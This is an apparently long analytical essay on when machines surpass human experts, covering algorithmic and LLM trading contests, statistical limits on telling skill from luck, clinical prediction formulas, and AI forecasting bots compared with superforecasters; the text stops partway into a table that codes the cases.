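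Most stock exchanges run a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can post a price or accept someone else's at any moment. Economists have long run small versions in laboratories, giving each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. A buyer with a maximum of $2.00 who pays $1.80 earns 20 cents.

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes the first continuous double auctions between people and software. The IBM team included Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon. They used two trading programs, ZIP and MGD. ZIP adds a profit margin to its limit price and adjusts the margin as the market moves. MGD estimates from recent trading how likely the market is to accept each price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. For a buyer with a limit of $2.00, a bid of $1.80 with a 50%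 chance of acceptance has an expected profit of 10 cents, and a bid of $1.90 with an 80% chance has an expected profit of 8 cents, so MGD would bid $1.80.

*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) reports six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs earned more in all six, with an average profit of 10,381 units against 7,358 for the people, or 41% more. On average, the programs earned 102.6% of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand, while the people earned 87.6%. A score above 100% means that the programs took some of the people's share. Speed alone did not explain the programs' lead, because the researchers made them pause for about a second between actions, or five seconds in one experiment, unless market activity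 ended the pause early.

Six experiments is a small sample, and laboratory subjects are not the best professional traders. But the result has held up. A decade later, De Luca and Cliff repeated the design with newer programs in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, and those programs also beat people. However, *Why Robots Failed* reports that people sometimes beat programs that handle one order at a time, though never programs that handle several.

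These auctions had fixed rules, quick feedback, a perfect simulator and conditions that the experimenters controlled. They lacked only perfect information, since every limit was private. As in Scrabble, hidden information was no great obstacle.

### Market making and order execution

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when both offers are filled. If it has misjudged the price, it finds out within seconds. Order execution means buying or selling a large block of shares without moving the price much. A trader can score each order the same day by comparing its average price with the price when the order arrived.

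Machines took over most of both jobs during the 2000s. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically attributed at least half of the trading volume in American shares to high-frequency firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second. Goldman Sachs had about 600 traders on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 and two in 2017.

No contest compared human traders with software, so the evidence is that firms replaced traders with programs, perhaps because the programs were cheaper rather than better. There is little doubt that software was better at market making in heavily traded shares, where prices can change many times in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react. These programs mostly followed rules that people had written, so machines surpassed the experts here with little help from AI.

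Virtu Financial, a market maker, told investors in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, a record unlike that of any manager who picks shares to hold for months.

### How little of a monthly return is predictable

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, tried to predict the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. They gave their models more than 900 signals, built from the state of the economy and 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent price trend. They tested the forecasts on data the models had not trained on and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in returns that a forecast accounts for.

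A simple forecast from three characteristics had an $R^2$ of 0.16%. An ordinary regression on all 900 signals was worse than no forecast at all, because it fitted noise. Neural networks and decision trees did best, with 0.33% to 0.40%, which leaves at least 99.6% of the variation unexplained. If forecasts and returns both follow a bell curve centred on zero, a model with an $R^2$ of 0.4% gets the direction right this often:

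$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.004} \approx 52\%$$

It takes a lot of bets to distinguish 52% from a coin toss. The usual yardstick is the *t-statistic*, the number of standard errors by which a result exceeds what luck alone would give on average, and researchers usually want at least 2. After $N$ independent bets that are right 52% of the time,

$$t = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{0.5/\sqrt{N}} = 0.04\sqrt{N}$$

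so $t = 2$ takes 2,500 bets. A market maker can make that many in a morning. An investor who makes one bet a month would need 208 years. A fund can bet on hundreds of shares at once, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so it has far fewer independent bets than holdings.

A weak signal can still be valuable. Gu and colleagues report that an investor who used their neural network to decide when to hold the American market would have earned about 50% more per unit of risk than one who held it throughout. That figure ignores trading costs and benefits from hindsight, because researchers had discovered many of the 94 characteristics by studying the same years of returns. The best networks had only three hidden layers, which Gu and colleagues attribute to finance having less data and a weaker signal than fields such as computer vision.

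### Telling skill from luck

The *Sharpe ratio*, named after the economist William Sharpe, measures return per unit of risk. It is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns, $\sigma$. After $T$ years the standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so

$$t = \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = S\sqrt{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T = \left(\frac{t}{S}\right)^2$$

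An investor with a Sharpe ratio $S$ of 0.5 therefore needs $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ years to reach $t = 2$. Daily records don't shorten the wait, because over shorter periods the average return shrinks faster than the standard deviation, which offsets the larger number of observations.

| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | Time to reach $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A language-model trading system, after costs | 0.22 | 83 years |
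| Holding the American stock market | 0.51 | 15 years |
| Gu and colleagues' best-known share-picking portfolio, before costs | 1.35 | 2 years |
| Virtu's market making | About 50 | Less than a day |

The last figure is a rough calculation from the single losing day in 1,238, on the assumption that daily profits followed a bell curve.

Sixteen years is also optimistic, because an investor whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching $t = 2$ by then and needs 36 years for an 84% chance. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will reach $t = 2$ by luck. So a manager can work a whole career without anyone knowing for certain whether they were good. Profits are quick to measure, but over months they don't meet one of Wei's conditions for a checkable task, that the score closely tracks the quality of the solution.

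### Why the patterns change

Three different things make financial patterns stop working, and they call for different remedies.

Changes in interest rates, technology and laws alter which companies do well. A portfolio that avoided shares in fast-growing companies missed out in 2020 but did relatively well in 2022, when interest rates rose and those shares fell sharply. Retraining a model should help, as it does in spam filtering and weather forecasting, but new data arrive slowly for anyone who invests by the month, since sixty years contain only 720 months.

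Patterns in share returns can become less profitable as rival investors learn about them. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (*Journal of Finance*, 2016) studied 97 characteristics that academics had reported as predictors of share returns. Profits from trading on them were 26% lower after the original study's data ended, and 58% lower after publication. At that rate, a pattern that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn 0.42% after publication. The 26% drop is roughly what one would expect if some of the patterns had been flukes. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further 32-point drop to investors who read the research and traded on it.

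A cleaner example comes from a laboratory contest in the early 1990s, when the Santa Fe Institute offered $10,000 in prizes for the best auction-trading program. The winner, a simple program called Kaplan's Sniper, waited until other traders had brought the buying and selling prices close together, then took the deal. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues explain that if every trader uses it, they all wait for each other, and almost no trading happens until time is nearly up.

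Funds can also hurt one another by holding the same shares. In the week to 15 October 2026, hedge funds that pick shares lost 2.9% as many of them sold shares in AI-related companies at once, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). They were still up 14.3% for the year. Retraining a model gives little protection against rivals, because they will also be drawn to any pattern it finds.

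**One's own trades move prices.** A common rule of thumb is that buying $Q$ shares on a day when $V$ change hands pushes the price against the buyer by about

$$\text{impact} = \sigma_d\sqrt{Q/V}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the share's typical daily movement. If that is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs 0.2% and an order for a quarter of it costs 1%. A trader who expects to gain 0.5% on a trade, and must both buy and sell, makes a profit only if each order stays below about 1.6% of the day's volume. The remedy is to trade less, which limits how much money the strategy can earn.

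Weather has only the first of these problems, because a forecast does not change a hurricane's course. Rivals and price impact are also the reason finance has no good simulator for large trades, since recorded prices, like recorded traffic, cannot show how others would have reacted.

### Live contests among language models

Since late 2025 several organisations have given language models real or simulated money to trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the American start-up Nof1 runs with real money. In the first round, from 18 October to 4 November 2025, six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency contracts, with borrowing of up to 20 times their own money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 last. According to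 80eight's *It turns out AI trading bots behave just like humans*, holding Bitcoin would have roughly broken even.

Fees caused much of the losses. A fee of 0.05% on a position 20 times the size of the account costs 1% of the account each time it is charged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its total loss, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. Qwen paid more, $1,654, but still won the contest. Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October, then lost most of the gain within about a week.

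The second round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each set. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. xAI's Grok 4.20 made the largest gain, 35%, under the rules that let it see its rivals' results. It placed 158 trades under those rules, while Qwen, the winner of the first round, placed 1,418.

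By the formula above, a model would need an annual Sharpe ratio of more than 9 to reach $t = 2$ in 17 days, so neither round could identify a good trader. Results across many contests are more informative. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg in an article carried by ThinkAdvisor that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software around them. Nof1 sells such software, but its own results are consistent with the first half of his claim.

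Other live tests are only a little longer. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), 21 models traded for 50 days, and those with high scores in a popular general ranking did not trade better. The results in *When Agents Trade* (2025) were more favourable, with some agents beating a buy-and-hold strategy, though none was best across all the assets. Despite this limited evidence, users are already putting real money into trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a 21-day deployment of 3,505 such agents in February and March 2026.

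### Models that remember the test period

Testing a strategy on past prices provides years of data at once, but a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. Hiding names and dates may not prevent this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found models could often reproduce old market figures almost exactly, even when researchers masked the data or told the models to ignore later events. Researchers can instead train a model only on text written before the test period. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but it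 is far smaller than the best models, so its results are weak evidence of how those would perform.

Careless data handling can also let future information into a test. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but it lost 0.07% when he matched them by the minute of publication and traded at the next opening. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published.

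These problems are widespread. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, trading costs or the selection of favourable settings. Of the ten studies with real prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The review cites a reproduction of one well-known system in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, the figure in the first row of the table above.

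Wang's own test is the most careful so far. He ran six models 91 times over three periods, with trading costs and with news timed to the minute. He hid names and dates in the runs below. The first row gives the lowest and highest average return among the six models.

| | 2026, January to November | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
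| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 index | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

The models beat the index in 2022 mostly because they held more than half of their money in cash. To separate this effect from skill, Wang calculated *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what a portfolio earned from its exposure to the whole market and to broad types of share. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' individual trades did about as well as picking a random share from the same industry on the same day. In 2020 they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery, with 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low.

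Wang also measured the effect of luck directly. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The uncertainty in a single year-long Sharpe ratio spanned 3.9 units, almost exactly what $t = S\sqrt{T}$ implies. The six models were small or mid-size, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

### Fund managers as the baseline

If the standard were the average professional, a machine could meet it without any intelligence by buying every share in an index. Index funds do this, and they have beaten most professionals for decades. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, 65% of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2024, and about nine in ten did worse over 15 years. This happens because, as Sharpe explained in 1991, all investors together own the whole market, so those who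 pick shares must on average earn the market's return before costs and less after costs.

The language models in Alpha Arena did far worse than a typical fund, which trails its index by perhaps one percentage point a year. Wang's agents came closer to a typical fund's performance, and the estimate of their average alpha was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Funds run by AI have not performed especially well either. The best-known public one, AIEQ, which charges 0.75% a year, opened in October 2017 with shares picked by IBM's Watson software. By the end of 2024 it had earned much less than the S&P 500. Big firms now use language models to read news and draft research, but most still keep a person in charge of trading decisions.

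The strongest evidence on the other side is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, whose computers trade on statistical patterns, usually over short periods. It earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. One of its leaders said it was right on 50.75% of its trades. An edge that small takes about 18,000 independent trades to distinguish from luck, which a fund trading at Medallion's pace makes quickly. People designed the system and kept improving it, and the firm limits the fund's size. Medallion's record supports the view that the time between a trade and its result matters more than whether the work is in finance.

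### Which financial tasks have a date

| Task | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated auctions | None | None | Programs won in 2001, but not against top traders |
| Market making and execution in busy shares | 2000s | About 2010 | Firms replaced people; nobody held a contest |
| Short-term statistical trading | None | None | Medallion's methods and trades are secret |
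| Picking investments over months | None | None | Too little evidence to identify the best people or machines |

In finance, machines took over the tasks where a trader gets thousands of results a day, such as market making. Fixed rules don't explain which tasks they took over, since an exchange's rules are the same for a market maker and a pension fund. Market makers face rivals who adapt, and they constantly revise their programs in response, but they can tell quickly from their results when a pattern has stopped working.

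Even after AI has surpassed the best people at picking investments, it could take a long time to establish when that happened. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is excellent for a fund, would need four years of live trading to reach $t = 2$, and developers now replace their models within months. The owners of a successful model would also have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity attracts rivals. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when such strategies start to work "you will not hear about it for a while".

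## Allowing for weak experts: clinical judgement and forecasting

When a machine surpasses experts depends on how good the experts are, and some professionals besides fund managers have also been weak predictors. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess sorted 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons by counting how many of 21 facts, such as the crime and the length of the sentence, were in the prisoner's favour. His count probably predicted success on parole better than two prison psychiatrists did, nearly seventy years before a program beat the world chess champion.

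### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying how skilled firefighters make decisions, expected to disagree about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer *valid cues*, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the professional must have had long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

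Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, experienced nurses could spot infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how, but interviews about particular cases revealed the cues they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

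Cues can be valid without giving certainty. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though it can't guarantee a win in any one hand.

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by the quality of their judgement. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed in this way.

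Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. In a *kind* environment, people get plentiful, accurate feedback on cases that resemble the ones they will judge later. In a *wicked* environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed, usually correctly, that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

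Wicked environments mislead machines too. The chest X-ray network that learned to recognise which hospital an image came from received feedback that was accurate at the training hospitals but a poor guide elsewhere.

### What people and machines both need

*Sage Against the Machine* sets Kahneman's conditions for human expertise beside Timothy Lillicrap's conditions for reinforcement learning and pairs them up.

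| A human expert needs | A reinforcement learner needs |
|---|---|
| A regular, predictable world | Well-specified episodes |
| Chances to learn from feedback | Freedom to try different actions |
| Rapid and unequivocal feedback | A well-defined reward |
| Many such chances | Lots of relevant data |

The last two pairs match closely. The first pair is the weakest match, because an episode such as a month of share trading can have a clear start and end and still be unpredictable. Stationarity is a better counterpart to a regular world.

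Kahneman and Klein also list the conditions for replacing a judge with a formula: a trustworthy list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Neural networks can work out the variables themselves, and the remaining conditions, apart from cost, are the requirements for learning from a labelled archive.

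Machines usually need far more examples than people do (a child learns to tell dogs from cats from a handful). But slow feedback does more harm to experts than to formulas, because people need feedback while a case is still fresh in their minds, whereas a formula can learn from stored results.

Weak cues hold back both sides, but again not equally. The *lens model*, a standard tool in research on judgement, explains why. If a judge has no useful information beyond what the formula uses, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes is

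$$r = G \, R_e \, R_s$$

Here $R_e$ is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcomes, $G$ measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge applies that weighting. If the three are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the judge's correlation with the outcomes is 0.38. A formula that applies the judge's own weights with perfect consistency has $R_s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.54.

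A crude model of an expert can beat the expert it is based on. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new patients, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly beat people in two situations. When cues are weak, people miss them or use them inconsistently. When cues are so strong that the task is nearly automatic, as with running airport trains, people sometimes stop paying attention. Between these extremes, experts can perform about as well as formulas.

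### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces its main passages. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the statistical formula predicted about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness.

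A typical study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Experienced counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. The differences were not statistically significant, so the counsellors' extra information and training did not measurably improve their predictions.

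In another study, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could have been luck. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation.

Burgess's parole study was less one-sided. The two psychiatrists were more accurate than the count when they predicted success (85% and 80% correct, against 76%) but less accurate when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). Meehl favoured the count because it had to cover everyone, while the psychiatrists could set aside doubtful cases.

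William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better in 63 and the clinicians in eight, and there was little difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. In an earlier paper, Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to clinicians having seen more information than the formula used.

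This evidence is limited because the studies mostly tested ordinary clinicians. Meehl thought it would take long-term studies to find out whether some clinicians were reliably better than a formula or just lucky for a while. A gap in accuracy can also be misleading in diagnosis. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), differences between diagnostic rules and clinicians probably come from different thresholds. A doctor who investigates every faint suspicion will miss fewer illnesses than a strict rule but raise more false alarms, and which is better depends on how much harm each error does.

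Even so, formulas had matched ordinary clinicians at several tasks by 1954, two years before a computer played checkers on television. These tasks had no simulator, no fixed rules and no fast feedback. The formulas succeeded with a small archive of past cases, against clinicians who were weak at prediction.

### Political experts and superforecasters

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. The questions included whether a government would fall. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that these specialists were barely better than chance. Simple rules that projected recent trends forward did better.

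The experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, inferring that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

Tetlock's later work suggests that this pessimism applies mainly to the long term. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011, most questions were settled within a year and forecasters received regular scores. A small group, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, did well in their first year and kept doing well, which luck could not explain. The questions were short-term enough to have valid cues, and the scores gave forecasters the feedback that television pundits never get. Anyone testing AI forecasting therefore has to specify whether the opponents are subject specialists or people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, which is a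 much higher standard.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs the most careful comparison of AI and expert forecasters. Developers enter bots, usually built on general-purpose models. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

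On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability $p_b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $p_h$, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_b}{p_h}$$

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 73%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for every season with a human team.

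| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up through 2024 and the first half of 2025, but within a year the gap had almost closed. In early 2026 the professionals still scored higher on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

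The latest result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as much as about 6 points in either direction. That range includes a small lead for the bots but excludes a gap like the one in 2025.

The professionals look stronger when judged individually. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026, and nine of the ten had done so in the spring. Some of those four may have been lucky, but surpassing the experts is defined as surpassing the best specialists, and the bots had not clearly done that.

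Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that anyone can enter. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, and no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, a simple bot that Metaculus runs had come 37th of 551. Totals depend partly on how many questions an entrant answers, which favours bots because they don't tire. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring 2026 Cup a Metaculus bot came 33rd among 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares the recent Cup results to exhibition matches, though he works with one of the AI forecasting companies and had no obvious reason to play them down.

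### Forecasting or copying the market

ForecastBench, run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the old questions and the new ones. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

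Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price, which makes it hard to tell forecasting from copying. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company Good Judgment, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It also objects that some questions meant to test judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reached a similar conclusion from the benchmark's own data. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they had been shown. None did reliably better, including the superforecasters, though they and the best AI system came close.

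Profits would be stronger evidence, since nobody can beat a market by copying it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of doing that is at most about 1 in 57,000. If the claim is true, the system had a real edge, though it might have come from reacting to news faster than other traders rather than from better judgement about the future.

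### Picking successful ventures

Forecasting whether a new business will attract money seems to depend more on judgement than on data. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, describes a test by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues. They used 30 technology projects that were raising money from the public online, all launched after the models' training data ended. Language models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, to rank the projects by predicted fundraising. The researchers compared these rankings with the predictions of 346 managers and three investors.

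Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better project in nearly four out of five pairs, while the best human results were about three out of five. The correlation between the model's ranking and the outcome was 0.74. Because there were only 30 projects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, but even 0.5 would be respectable. Combining human and AI judgements gave worse predictions than the AI's alone, just as the counsellors had made an equation's forecasts worse by adjusting them.

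The test measured only how much money a campaign raised, which is known within weeks, not whether the business survived. Three investors are also a small sample of specialists. Csaszar does not claim a "chess moment", partly because strategy has no recognised champion to beat.

### Progress without a simulator or fast feedback

Forecasting has few of the five features. It has no simulator, the answers take weeks or months to arrive, and the world changes between questions. The gap between AI and human forecasters on Metaculus still closed in about a year, faster than Wei's law would suggest.

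One explanation is that the models could learn to forecast from sources other than forecasts. They had already learned from a huge archive of text about past events, which contains the historical frequencies that good forecasters start from. Training on tasks with checkable answers had also made them better at searching, reading and calculating, which make up much of the work of forecasting. De Neufville says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. The system he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He has come to think that people often use judgement only because the full analysis would take too long.

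The Michigan study offers some support for this explanation. Models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, tended to make better predictions about the ventures.

The software around the model also matters. Alexander says an AI superforecaster is usually a frontier model with a *scaffold*, a program that leads it through a long research process. The system from Cassi AI that topped ForecastBench in July splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before it gives a final probability. Current information helps most when conditions have changed since the model's training ended.

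Metaculus can roughly measure how much the scaffold helps, because it enters many models with the same plain prompt. The prompt asks for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer, and it reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. At least one of these bots reached the top ten in every tournament before spring 2026, when none did. The top places went to developers with more elaborate systems, such as the winner's, which runs several research processes in parallel.

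Combining forecasts helps because it removes noise, which is also why Goldberg's formulas beat his clinicians. In the spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots cancelled the gain, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

The slow feedback also matters less than it seems, because there are many questions to learn from. A developer can enter hundreds a season and compare versions of a bot on them. Like solved protein structures, older questions already have known answers, so developers can also train models on them, provided the answers were not in the models' earlier training data.

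Finally, the professionals face the same slow feedback. They can't practise on a million past elections, so they may be further below the best possible performance than a chess champion is, and a machine would then need less skill to match them.

### Better than the experts, but how good?

A machine can beat the experts and still be bad at the task. The clerk's equation in Minnesota did at least as well as the counsellors, but for the men it accounted for only 20% of the variation in grades (a correlation of 0.45). In the lens model, $R_e$ measures how accurate the formula is, and the gap between $R_e$ and the expert's $r$ measures its lead over the expert. Chess programs are strong on both measures, while many clinical formulas outperform the experts but are not very accurate.

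ForecastBench's scale makes the same distinction for event forecasting. It converts the average Brier score $B$ into an index:

$$100\,(1 - \sqrt{B})$$

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems in the autumn of 2026. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning just over 61. The best forecasters, human and machine, were therefore less than two fifths of the way from 50 to 100. They can't be expected to reach 100, because some events are still undetermined when the question is asked, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is due to chance and how much to skill that neither humans nor machines have yet.

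| Task | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clinical, academic and parole outcomes | 1954 | 2000 against typical clinicians; none against the best |
| Long-range political forecasts | 2005 | 2005 against subject specialists, with simple extrapolation |
| Public events within months | 2026 | None; level with professional forecasters |
| Money raised by new ventures | 2026 | None; 30 projects and no recognised best investors |

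People making decisions often want conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a government cut police budgets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that specialists still thought them behind the top superforecasters in November 2026. These forecasts are also harder to score, because only one of the policies being compared is ever carried out. The institute therefore tests the systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

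## Weighing the features together

Eighteen of the cases have enough evidence to compare. Twelve have a defensible date, and in the other six nobody has shown that a machine is better than the best specialists. The comparison gives a rough idea of which features tended to come with an early date, although several entries are debatable.

### Coding the cases

These rules settle most of the doubtful entries:

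- The date is the defensible one. For two-player limit hold'em that means 2015, when Cepheus essentially solved the game, and not 2008, when Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals.
- Outside games, a case has perfect information if the solver receives everything that determines the answer. An amino-acid sequence largely determines a protein's shape, so proteins qualify, though some proteins switch between two shapes.
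- A case has fixed rules if a written text settles what counts as success without anyone's judgement. Drugs fail this test because regulators weigh benefit against harm.
- A case is stationary if a program that succeeded once could keep succeeding for years with little retraining. Hold'em players change their habits, but an equilibrium strategy loses to none of them on average, so hold'em qualifies.
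- Feedback is fast if a reliable score for a new attempt arrives within a day.
- A simulator must cover everything that decides the result, including opponents, and must be cheap to run.
- A labelled archive must hold right answers. Records of human games don't count, because they show what people played and not what they should have played. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie had started from such records, but the stronger version announced later in 2017 learned without them.
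- Experts are strong if they learn from plentiful, quick feedback. They are weak if they lack it, if nobody does the task for a living, or if (as in market making) human reactions are too slow.

A question mark shows an entry that another coder could reasonably reverse.

| Case | Date | Perfect information | Fixed rules | Stationary | Fast feedback | Simulator | Archive | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
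| Checkers | 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Backgammon | 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Chess | 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
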